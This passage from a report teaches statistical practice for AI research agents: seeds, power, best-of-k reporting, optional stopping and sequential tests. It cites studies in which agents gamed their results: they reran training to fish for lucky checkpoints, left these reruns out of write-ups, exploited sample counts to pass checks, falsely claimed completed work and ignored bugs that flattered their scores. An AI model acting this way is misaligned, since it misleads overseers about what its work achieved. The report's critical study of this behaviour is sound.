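Suppose the agent trains the sorter with five seeds and gets accuracies of 89.4%, 89.9%, 90.1%, 90.3% and 90.8%.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores / 5 | 90.1% | The score to expect from a typical seed |
| Standard deviation | √(sum of squared distances from the mean / 4) | 0.51 points | How far single runs tend to fall from the mean |
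| Standard error | Standard deviation / √5 | 0.23 points | How far this mean tends to fall from the mean over all seeds |
| 95% confidence interval | Mean ± 2.78 × standard error | 89.5% to 90.7% | A range that would contain the mean over all seeds in 95% of such experiments |

The multiplier 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the true scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.5 from five seeds is compatible with a true one between 0.3 and 1.4.

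As the agent runs more seeds, the standard error keeps shrinking, but the standard deviation stays at about half a point. An engineer who will train the sorter only once more needs the standard deviation, and can expect from these five runs that the next one will land between about 88.5% and 91.7%. Somebody comparing two methods needs the standard error. Both "90.1 ± 0.5" and "90.1 ± 0.2" correctly describe the five runs, so a report has to state which quantity follows the ± sign.

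Now suppose the baseline averages 89.8% over five seeds, with the same standard deviation. The new method leads by 0.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.23² + 0.23²), or 0.33. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.45 to 1.05 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new method is better or worse than the baseline.

An interval reflects only what varied between the runs. If all five runs used the same code, split and test reviews, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from all three and will usually be too narrow for a claim about the method in general.

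### Reporting the best seed

If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten seeds will on average score about 0.8 points (1.54 × 0.5) above the method's mean. If an agent compares that best score with a single baseline run, a new method that has no effect will still beat the baseline ten times out of eleven. Running more seeds makes the estimate of the mean more precise but raises the expected maximum, to about 1.3 points above the mean with 100 seeds.

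Part of a lucky seed's advantage can be real, because one set of weights may be slightly better than another. A company that deploys that model keeps the benefit. But the method has not improved, and the advantage will probably disappear when the code or data changes, because the same seed will then produce a different model.

Karpathy's autoresearch agent logged a lucky random seed as progress. In a March 2026 Hacker News discussion, Karpathy wrote that autoresearch was "very far from hyperparameter tuning". A user called categoricalrift replied that the last "Kept Improvement" on Karpathy's plot was titled "random seed 42 -> 137". The agent had changed the seed, got a lower loss and kept the change, as its loop required. Karpathy later noted that seed 137 did not help in another session.

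The agent gave its seed change an honest title, so anyone who read the plot could discount it. Karpathy could have prevented the change by putting the seed in the file that the agent must not touch, but luck would still have affected the results. Many ordinary edits, such as adding a layer, change which random numbers reach which weights and so act partly like a new seed. A loop that runs each edit once and keeps it if the result improves will keep some of these edits because of luck, and their titles will make them look more like real improvements.

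Two newer agents reran experiments knowing that this would inflate their scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test whether an agent can find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. The unseen paper was about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to invent, code and test a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline.

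Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from reruns, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran near-identical training runs to get higher scores by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so an agent that does this can pick both the luckiest run and the luckiest point within it. If ten runs each had five checkpoints with independent errors in their scores, the agent would be choosing the best of 50.

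Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up briefly, and only for some metrics, while Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye say the transcripts show that both agents recognised the effect on their scores and went ahead. This is close to the dishonest version of the five-seed example at the start of this report, but Owen and Bye do not settle how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

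InnovationEval has so far used only one target paper, so the 15% is weak evidence of how agents would do on other research problems. The evidence about the reruns is stronger because it comes from the agents' transcripts. Even GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, fell short of SDPO's result. An agent that can't get a real gain from 3,000 GPU-hours still has to submit something, and a few more reruns will nearly always produce a higher score.

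### How many seeds a small gain needs

Before running anything, the agent can calculate how many seeds it needs to detect a gain of a given size. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and δ the true gain. To detect the gain with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

seeds. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power. The factor of 2 is there because both methods' means are uncertain. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the formula gives 43.6, so the agent needs 44 seeds for each method, or 88 runs. At autoresearch's five minutes a run, that takes more than seven hours, most of a night in which the agent could have tried nearly 90 other ideas.

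The required number of seeds grows quickly as the gain shrinks. Detecting a gain of 0.15 points would take 175 seeds per method, while detecting a gain of 0.5 points would take 16. The next table shows the effect of using fewer than 44 seeds to look for the 0.3-point gain.

| Seeds per method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference that counts as significant | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 |
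|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 points | 0.80 points | 11% |
| 5 | 0.32 points | 0.62 points | 16% |
| 10 | 0.22 points | 0.44 points | 27% |
| 20 | 0.16 points | 0.31 points | 47% |
| 44 | 0.11 points | 0.21 points | 80% |

These figures apply when the agent knows σ. If it estimates σ from three or five runs, its chances are lower still.

The third column shows that small experiments also exaggerate the gains they detect. With five seeds per method, a measured difference must be at least 0.62 points to count as significant. That is twice the true gain, so any significant result in the right direction will overstate the gain at least twofold. An agent that reports only its significant results will log gains that shrink when someone repeats the experiments, even if every method works.

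In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running animal, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Researchers in the field still often ran only a few seeds per task when Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They showed that the resulting uncertainty was large enough to change conclusions from published comparisons. Since many laboratories couldn't do far more runs, they recommended combining results across tasks, reporting confidence intervals, and averaging only the middle half of the runs so that a few extreme ones don't determine the result.

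An agent can sometimes use fewer runs by giving both methods the same seeds and comparing their scores seed by seed. If a seed that raises one method's score also tends to raise the other's, much of the random variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, 22 seeds per method estimate the difference as precisely as 44 seeds per method would without pairing.

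In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a test from August 2026, agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. In 42 of about 100 runs, they discovered that repeating a recipe on the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because GPUs are not fully deterministic. This variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent could compare two recipes on a shared seed and see differences that separate seeds would have hidden. A difference on one seed may not hold on others, so such a comparison is better for screening recipes than for supporting a final claim.

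The same seed also doesn't guarantee the same random numbers. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a comparison in which an agent used fallback code that ran the problems one after another and changed how the program drew its random numbers. After a review found the mismatch, the agent restored a separate seed for each problem and reran the candidate, whose score fell from 42.6 to 28.6. For paired runs, the agent should give each random part of the program its own seed, so that an extra draw in one part doesn't change the numbers drawn in the others.

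Running 44 seeds for every edit would take too much compute, and most edits don't need them. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), written by somebody who set a record for fast training, describes a routine that uses fewer runs. The author first ran each idea once and dropped about a third of them because they were plainly worse. One made training fail completely, and another raised the loss by 0.04 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss). The remaining ideas got eight runs each, for which the author estimated the noise at about 0.0014 nats. The 0.04 increase was so much larger than this noise that a second run was unnecessary.

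One run is much less reliable for small gains. In the review-sorter example, a method that is truly 0.3 points better will lose to the baseline about one time in three if each gets a single seed. Prime Intellect saw weaker models abandon whole families of ideas after one seed. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed.

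An agent that screens ideas with one seed each should leave the screening run out of the final average, because an idea that passed probably had some luck on that seed. It should also fix the number of further seeds in advance, since adding seeds until the result becomes significant is optional stopping.

### The same idea in different code

Running more seeds gives a more precise measurement of one program, but another agent given the same idea would have written different code. For *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many independent programs for each idea to measure how much these differences in code matter.

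Each idea was written on a card that specified what a program had to do and left other choices open. Agents made 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks that involved classifying the rows of a table. The baseline was gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees. The two later parts of the study used four kinds of idea: stopping training early, dropping some input columns, transforming the columns to make them uncorrelated, and switching to another kind of classifier. "Bounded" agents had four model calls and two chances to repair their code, while "Agentic" ones worked in an ordinary coding session.

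In the last and largest part of the study, the accuracy of programs that followed the same card had a standard deviation of 1.17 points for Bounded agents and 0.98 for Agentic ones. Across the whole study, 69% to 83% of programs, depending on the group, had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. An agent that tested one of those programs on three seeds would have reported a standard deviation of zero, making the result look certain, even though a rewrite of the same idea could easily have scored a point higher or lower.

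These proportions shouldn't be applied to neural networks, because gradient boosting makes little use of random numbers, and the programs that switched to the other classifier gave the same results with every seed. For the early-stopping idea, the seed mattered more than the code. Some of the spread also came from small test sets. On one typical card, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.50% on 160 test items, a difference of two items. Still, the differences between programs were not all noise, since a program that did better than its siblings on one part of the data tended to do so on another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68.

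Ning and colleagues then tested whether an agent picks better ideas when it scores several programs for each. They specified four main tests before seeing the new final results and froze the selections about a minute before the final evaluation began. For each type of agent, one test compared choosing by one program's score with choosing by the mean of five, and another compared the best of three with the mean of three. None found a clear difference (after adjustment for multiple tests, every p-value was at least 0.56). This is only weak evidence that averaging doesn't help, because every rule chose equally well on 7 of the 18 tasks for Bounded agents and 10 of the 18 for Agentic ones.

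A secondary comparison, also specified in advance, is more useful in practice. After selecting an idea by the mean score of five programs, the researchers kept its best-scoring program and compared it with twelve new programs for the same idea. The table shows average gains over the baseline in accuracy points. The first row is derived from the differences that Ning and colleagues report.

| What the gain refers to | Bounded | Agentic |
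|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used for selection | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Selected program, on the final test data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on the final test data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The second row is the relevant one for a company that will reuse the selected code, while the third is for a researcher who wants to tell other people that the idea works, because those people will write their own code. The gap between the two rows is the advantage of the selected code, which was 0.38 points for Bounded agents (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 for Agentic ones (0.05 to 1.12).

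A few tasks account for most of these averages. The median premium was about 0.03 points for Bounded agents and 0.02 for Agentic ones. Among programs that an AI judge had found faithful to the card, the Agentic premium was 0.33 points, and removing one task cut it to 0.01. The study therefore shows that selected code can make an idea look much better than it is on some tasks, but it doesn't support subtracting 0.4 points from every result.

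New programs written for the selected idea performed worse on average than the baseline on a third of tasks for Bounded agents and 22% for Agentic ones. Letting the selection rule keep the baseline halved both figures, but the rule then rejected an idea that would have helped on 28% of tasks for Bounded agents and 17% for Agentic ones.

An agent that wants to judge an idea must divide its budget between writing new programs and running more seeds for each. Ning and colleagues use a classical result from survey sampling. If σ_M is the standard deviation between programs, σ_R the standard deviation between seeds, J the number of programs and K the number of seeds for each, then the variance of the idea's average score is

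σ_M² / J + σ_R² / (J × K).

More seeds shrink only the second term. If writing a program costs c_M and running one seed costs c_R, the total cost is J × (c_M + K × c_R), and the best number of seeds per program is

K = (σ_R / σ_M) × √(c_M / c_R).

A second seed is worth running only when c_M / c_R is greater than 2σ_M² / σ_R², where c_M is the time to write and check a program, c_R is the time to test one seed, and σ_M² and σ_R² are the variances between programs and between seeds. In this study, the threshold was about 13 for Bounded agents and 9.5 for Agentic ones. Bounded agents took 35 seconds to write and check a program and 14 to test a seed, a ratio of 2.6. Agentic ones took 46 and 12 seconds, a ratio of 3.7. Both ratios were below the threshold, so the agents' best policy was to write a new program each time and run it once.

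A second seed can become worthwhile when training is noisier or programs take longer to write. Suppose programs and seeds each contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 points to the review sorter's accuracy, writing a program takes 30 minutes, and a training run takes five. The ratio of writing time to training time is 6, which is above the threshold of 2, so a second seed is worthwhile. The agent could complete any row of this table in ten hours.

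| Seeds per program | Programs that fit in ten hours | Standard error of the idea's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.17 points |
| 2 | 15 | 0.16 points |
| 3 | 13 | 0.16 points |
| 10 | 7 | 0.20 points |
| 114 | 1 | 0.50 points |

Running one, two or three seeds per program makes little difference, but running 114 seeds of one program is a poor way to learn about the idea. If the company only wants to know how well that one program trains, the 114 seeds are the right choice, because the variation between programs is irrelevant.

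Ning and colleagues' later programs all came from one family of models, and their tasks used small tables that a processor can handle in seconds. Nobody seems to have measured σ_M in the same way for large neural networks, for which a second implementation would be expensive.

### How training contests check a record

Some model-training contests set statistical standards for new records. *Modded-NanoGPT* is the home page of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. According to a copy of the rules in *modded nanogpt*, entrants must supply enough run logs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28, so a single run below 3.28 is not enough. Parameter Golf, a similar contest from OpenAI, also sets a minimum gain. Its *record submissions* page requires an improvement of at least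 0.005 nats over the current record, as well as significance at 1%, which stops entrants from using many runs to prove a trivial difference.

Prime Intellect's August test applied a stricter version of the speedrun rule to 153 agent runs. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds. A program that the agent could not edit accepted the claim only if the mean loss was below 3.27859, a threshold chosen so that a claim would pass by luck alone about one time in 1,000. That threshold implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 nats between single runs. Prime Intellect added these constraints because agents in earlier tests had exploited the number of samples to get past the statistical check.

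Such a margin is necessary because agents run so many experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. If 10,000 equally good recipes were each run once, with that standard deviation, the luckiest would look about 0.005 nats better than it was. That is more than three times the margin that the August test required of an eight-run mean.

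The stricter check also raised the baseline from the 3,250 training steps accepted on the public leaderboard to 3,290 under Prime Intellect's rule. Comparing the agents' results under the stricter check with the leaderboard's number would have understated their improvement by 40 steps.

The rule has two weaknesses. The chance of one in 1,000 applies to each claim, so an agent that submits 100 different recipes with a true loss of exactly 3.28 has up to a 10% chance that at least one passes. And because every claim uses the same eight seeds, an agent could gradually overfit its recipe to them, as it could to a validation set. Testing the final record on eight new seeds would fix the second problem with little extra compute.

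Prime Intellect's ranking of the agents is noisier than its check of their records. Two runs of the same model with the same software ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. At that point, Fable 5's record was 3,010 steps and Opus 5's was 3,045, a gap that could easily be luck. The weakest results, around 3,240, were probably too far behind to be explained by luck. Prime Intellect also disclosed that it started at least three runs for most models and continued only the best. If run results are normally distributed, the best of three will be about 40 steps ahead of that model's average.

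### A reporting rule

Before comparing two methods, an agent should write down the seeds it will use and the smallest gain that would matter, and give both methods the same number of seeds. If the power formula gives more runs than the budget allows, the agent can test for a larger effect, pool several tasks, or accept beforehand that the result may be inconclusive. The usual alternative is to run only three seeds, which at the sizes in the table above misses a real difference nearly nine times out of ten.

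The report should then give every seed's score, including failed runs, with the mean, the standard deviation and a confidence interval for the difference between the methods. It should also state what varied between runs. For the five-seed example, this takes three sentences:

> The new method averaged 90.1% (standard deviation 0.5) and the baseline 89.8% (0.5) over seeds 1 to 5, which we fixed in advance. The difference was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to 1.05, so we can't tell which method is better. All runs used the same code, data split and 1,000 test reviews.

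The agent can also report the best score if it labels it as the best of k runs and treats the baseline the same way. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on research-engineering tasks, takes the best of k attempts under stated time budgets. Readers can interpret the resulting score because they know k.

During a long search, a program can apply most of the rule without human help. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much the score varies between seeds. It then reruns each apparent improvement on several seeds and counts it only if the gain is at least twice that variation and every seed meets a hard safety limit. Finally, it removes the edits one at a time to find out which produced the gain.

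That system leaves out any rerun whose best training loss is more than double the original's, to exclude runs that were short of computing resources. The same filter would hide that a method fails to train on one seed in five, so an agent that copies it should report how many runs it excluded. The system's threshold for keeping an edit is also low for a long search. If the noise unit is the standard error of the difference, about 2.3% of useless edits will pass. An agent that tests hundreds of edits needs either a stricter threshold, as in the speedrun, or a confirmation run on new seeds for every edit it has kept.

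## When to stop experimenting

Optional stopping means ending an experiment because the results so far are favourable, rather than following a rule set in advance. An agent that does this can mislead its readers even if it runs both methods with the same seeds and reports every score.

Early stopping is a normal technique for training a single model, and is separate from the decision to stop experimenting. When a model is trained to sort reviews, for example, its accuracy on the validation reviews usually rises for a while, then falls as the model begins to memorise the training set. With early stopping, the program ends the training run around the peak, or goes back to the checkpoint with the best validation score. This is good practice, but the validation score at that step is a little too high because the step was chosen for its high score on the same data. Testing the model on reviews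 not used for training or validation removes that error. When two methods are compared, using the same stopping rule for both keeps the comparison fair.

Early stopping ends one training run. Optional stopping ends the whole investigation, and an agent can do it in several ways.

### Stopping at the first good score

Suppose the agent knows the baseline's average accuracy exactly, the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and every variant the agent tries is exactly as good as the baseline. Half of the variants will beat the baseline by luck. If the agent stops at the first one that does, it will report an average gain of 0.4 points.

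A stricter target doesn't solve the problem if the agent can keep trying. A useless variant beats the baseline by a full point only about once in 44 tries, but an agent that allows itself 100 tries has a 90% chance of finding one that does. If it does, it will report a gain of about 1.2 points.

An agent can also let a run finish and report its best checkpoint. This resembles early stopping, but the comparison is unfair if the agent chose the selection rule after seeing the scores, or if the baseline is scored only on its last checkpoint. Fable 5 went further in InnovationEval and reran training to get more checkpoints to choose from.

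### Testing after every batch of seeds

The best-studied form of optional stopping is adding data until a difference becomes significant. An agent runs a batch of seeds for each method and tests the difference at the 5% level. If the result is significant, it stops. Otherwise it runs another batch and tests all the data again.

When two methods being compared are equally good, each extra test is another chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the overall chance of a false positive when a test is run after each of several equal-sized batches.

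| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Testing five times at the 5% level as data accumulates gives a 14% chance of a false positive. Each test includes all the earlier data, so its result is usually close to the one before, and the chance is lower than the 23% for five independent tests. It still climbs towards 100% as the tests continue, so an agent with unlimited compute can always get a significant result eventually. About half of the false positives favour the new method. An agent that stops only when the new method is significantly ahead will therefore claim a false gain in about 7% of studies with five tests, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

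People checked results partway through experiments long before agents did. Pocock surveyed cancer trials and found that the organisers of 33 out of 40 had analysed results while the trial was still running. Twenty-two of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. An agent can look at its results after every run, whereas a trial committee might look at its data twice a year.

### Debugging only when results disappoint

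A bug that scrambles some of the training labels can lower a score, and one that lets test examples into the training set can raise it. An agent that looks for bugs only after a bad result will fix the ones that lower scores and leave in the ones that raise them.

Suppose the new method is exactly as good as the baseline. In 20% of projects, a bug in the agent's code lowers the new method's score by 2 points, and in another 20%, a bug raises it by 2 points. The agent finds every bug it looks for and fixes it correctly.

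| Bug in the new method's code | Share of projects | Measured gain with no debugging | Gain if the agent debugs only after a loss | Gain if the agent always debugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score | 20% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the score | 20% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Average over projects | | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |

Every fix was correct and made one program's score more accurate. But the average result is less accurate than it would be with no debugging, because false losses no longer balance the false gains.

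Even fixing a harmless bug can cause bias, because the agent has to rerun the experiment with new random numbers. With the 0.5-point spread between runs used above, an agent that fixes something and reruns once whenever the first score is below the baseline will report an average gain of 0.2 points. If it keeps fixing and rerunning until the score is above the baseline, the average gain is 0.4 points, just as if it had tried new variants.

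The agent can avoid both problems by making its checks independent of the result. It can run the same checks on both methods before it sees any scores, and rerun both methods after any fix.

Agents sometimes leave convenient bugs alone. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research attempts by a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. The system's agents described degenerate outputs, including a prediction error of exactly zero, as "successful hypothesis validation". An error of zero nearly always means something is broken. In another case, the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, and the system tested its hypothesis anyway.

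The agents that Garikaparthi and colleagues studied tended to blame bad results on the hyperparameters or the length of training, not on the idea. That is consistent with one-sided debugging, in which an agent looks harder for bugs when results are bad than when they are good, but nobody seems to have measured how often agents do this. A researcher could plant the same bug in two copies of a project, alter the displayed scores so that one copy seems to succeed and the other to fail, and count how often the agent looks for the bug in each.

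### Fixed plans and stricter limits

The simplest way to avoid repeated testing is to fix the number of runs in advance. If the power formula gives 44 seeds per method, the agent runs all 44 for each method and tests once. This is hard to get wrong, but comparing two methods will take 88 runs even if the first 20 leave little doubt.

A group-sequential design lets the agent run several tests, with a stricter p-value limit at each one so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from an online statistics text, compares the p-values that different designs require at each of five tests.

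| Test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

Pocock's limits make it easiest to stop early. The other two make early stopping hard and leave the threshold for the last test close to the ordinary one. They probably suit agents better, because a handful of seeds gives a poor estimate of the spread between runs, which makes the first tests the least trustworthy.

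Pocock uses a lymphoma trial to show how repeated testing changes the threshold for significance. At the fifth analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two drugs, a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single test, but with five tests the limit was 0.0158, so the result was "interesting but inconclusive". At the third analysis, the response rates had been almost equal.

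Looking at the results more often raises the maximum amount of data needed but usually lowers the amount used. In the online text's calculations for three tests and 90% power, Pocock's design needs up to 15% more data than a single-test plan, but uses 28% less on average if the effect is as large as planned. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs up to 2% more and uses 20% less on average.

The agent has to decide the number of tests beforehand. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* notes that McPherson wanted trial protocols to specify both the number and the timing of tests. The later Lan–DeMets spending function does not require fixing the number in advance.

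These designs limit how often an agent makes a false claim, but they don't make the reported gain accurate. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes a simulation of trials that used Pocock's limits with up to ten tests, where the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations. Among the trials that reached significance, the average estimated effect was 0.53. An agent that stops early with a valid test should still measure the size of the gain on new seeds.

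### Testing by betting

Anytime-valid tests are designed for open-ended loops, which have no planned number of tests. The agent can check the evidence after every result, however long the loop runs, and the chance of a false positive stays below the chosen level.

One such test works like a series of bets. The agent runs the old and new review sorters on the same reviews, one at a time, and ignores every review that both get right or both get wrong. Exactly one sorter is right on each remaining review, and if the new sorter is no better than the old one, it wins at most half of these. The agent starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the new sorter before each review, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it.

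| Review | Old sorter | New sorter | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 1.50 |
| 2 | Right | Right | 1.50 (ignored) |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | 2.25 |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | 1.13 |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | 1.69 |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | 2.53 |

The agent accepts the new sorter if the wealth ever reaches 20. If the two sorters are equally good, each bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Suppose the agent played many such games, stopping each one if the wealth reached 20. If more than one game in 20 got there, the average wealth would be above 1, which is impossible with fair bets. A new sorter that is only as good as the old one therefore has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, no matter how often the agent checks the results.

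Wealth reaches 20 after eight wins in a row, 10 wins with one loss, or 11 wins with two losses. The edit that made the sorter ignore exclamation marks fixed nine mistakes and caused four new ones, so its final wealth would be only 2.4. A keep-if-better loop accepts that edit, but the betting test would reject it unless the first eight of those 13 reviews were all wins.

The test can also miss real improvements. If p is the new sorter's chance of winning a review on which the two differ, the logarithm of the wealth changes on average by

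p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5

per review, which is positive only when p is above 63%. A sorter that wins 60% of these reviews is really better, yet with half-wealth bets its wealth will tend towards zero as the data accumulate. Betting a fifth of the wealth would work for this sorter, but it would take about 150 such reviews.

To compare two methods across seeds, the agent could run both on each seed and count a win whenever the new method scores higher. In the earlier example, where the true gain was 0.3 points and the standard deviation was 0.5, a fixed-size test needed 44 seeds per method. Half-wealth bets would need roughly 85 pairs of runs on average if the scores in each pair are independent. Some of the extra runs are needed because the bets ignore the size of each win. An agent that can commit to a fixed number of seeds, or to a few planned tests, will usually need fewer runs.

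### PACE and its guarantee

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applied this test to a simple self-improvement loop. In each round, a separate language model suggested one edit to the instructions of a small Qwen2.5 model, which answered school mathematics and science questions. The loop compared the edited instructions with the current ones on the same 40 questions in every round. Each bet in the test stakes half of the current wealth, and PACE accepts the edit when the wealth reaches 20.

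In mathematics runs where no large improvement was available, the ordinary keep-if-better loop accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. When tested on 120 separate questions, 72% to 100% of those edits were no better than what they replaced. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. In other runs, Shawn planted a harmful instruction whose removal would be a large real improvement. PACE accepted only that change, while the ordinary loop also accepted useless and harmful edits. For one of the two models, though, both loops ended with the same gain. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop each comparison early.

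These results support testing in general more than betting in particular, since a paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE. PACE was also very strict, because wealth can't reach 20 until an edit has won at least eight more questions than it has lost. In one pass through the loop's 40 questions, that is a gain of 20 percentage points, so PACE would reject most ordinary improvements along with the noise. When Shawn planted a milder fault worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 on average and the ordinary loop recovered all 18.

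The 5% guarantee covers one comparison between a candidate and the current version, not a whole run, so an agent that tests 100 useless edits could still accept up to five on average. The guarantee also requires that the questions did not influence which edit the agent chose to test. Agents routinely break this condition by writing an edit to fix the answers to questions they failed, or by resubmitting a rejected edit with a small change. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before testing, or reusing questions from round to round, also voids the guarantee. Shawn accepts that the theorem does not cover reuse and relies on the experiments to show that reuse does little harm.

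It is also unclear how much harm the useless edits do. The weakest model in Shawn's runs lost 4.9 points with the ordinary loop. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones, where more cautious acceptance rules did not outperform keep-if-better.

### How agents actually stop

Agents often declare success when they haven't succeeded. *Into the Unknown* (2026), by Kim and colleagues, tested nine agents on 15 research problems each, and in 68 of the 135 submissions the agent falsely claimed to have completed work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites FrontierChallenge, a test of scientific workflows in which 641 of 849 failed Claude Code runs (75.5%) ended with a statement that the work was complete. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a much smaller test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but checks confirmed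 none of them.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge read the full records of 800 runs by eight agents, including their code and logs. The judge found that agents overclaimed in 78.1% of the runs and left known problems uncorrected in 82.5%. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, though labels that depend on judging an agent's thinking are less reliable than those that can be checked against a file.

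None of this measures optional stopping. An agent that declares a failed run complete may have stopped because a result looked favorable, or because it misread the result or had run out of ideas.

There is less evidence on giving up too soon. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on tasks built from scientific software, Claude Haiku spent an average of 7.7 minutes on failed attempts and never ran out of budget. A Qwen model spent 48.5 minutes on failed attempts and ran out of budget in 37.3% of its attempts. The paper warns that how a run ended doesn't show why the agent stopped. But in 28% of model-task pairs, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure, so an agent that gives up after one failure will sometimes abandon a task it could have solved.

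*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.5 that tried to improve the wildfire component of an ecosystem model. The agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report. In one run, it tried to stop at a score within noise of the baseline, and a separate monitoring program made it continue. In another, the monitor forced a further search and the baseline remained the best answer, so the extra search did not produce a spurious improvement. The paper describes a few runs and does not report how often these outcomes occur.

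More time does not always help. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours, and the results did not improve. Their agents also stopped too early in some cases and too late in others. One cancelled three training jobs after 52 minutes because the logs were empty, while another waited eight hours for a job that had already crashed.

Telling an agent when to stop may not help much. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested this on agents that search for answers to questions. When the instructions stated a budget, agents tended to stop at the deadline instead of when the evidence justified it. When the instructions allowed answers without evidence, one model answered before it had any real result in 55% of the cases where the source would have recovered after three failures. These agents were not running experiments, but the results suggest putting a stopping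 rule in the program that controls the agent as well as in its instructions.

Nobody seems to have counted how often agents keep adding random seeds until a difference becomes significant, or tested whether an agent stops sooner after a good score than after a bad one.

### When it makes sense to stop early

During exploration, it is often efficient to stop at a promising result and move on. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, of which 10 are really half a point better than the baseline and 90 do nothing. It knows the baseline's average, and runs vary by 0.5 points. The agent could run ten seeds for every idea. Or it could run one seed for each, drop every idea that is less than half a point ahead of the baseline, and confirm the rest on ten new seeds. Both plans end with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

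| Plan | Runs | Real improvements found | Useless ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds for every idea | 1,000 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| One seed, then ten new seeds for promising ideas | about 290 | 4.7 | 0.7 |

The quick plan misses half of the real improvements. But an agent that can always think of more ideas could use it to screen about 340 of them with 1,000 runs, finding about 16 real improvements and accepting two or three useless ideas. Shawn similarly concedes that a strict test is the wrong tool when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than accepting a false one.

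Some statisticians hold that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence. If the agent starts with a prior probability that the new method is better and updates it on the data, the updated probability depends only on the prior and the data, whatever made the agent stop. But most of an agent's edits do nothing, so a sensible prior would be low and the agent would still need strong evidence that an edit helped. The prior also can't correct for runs that the agent left out or bugs that it chose not to look for.

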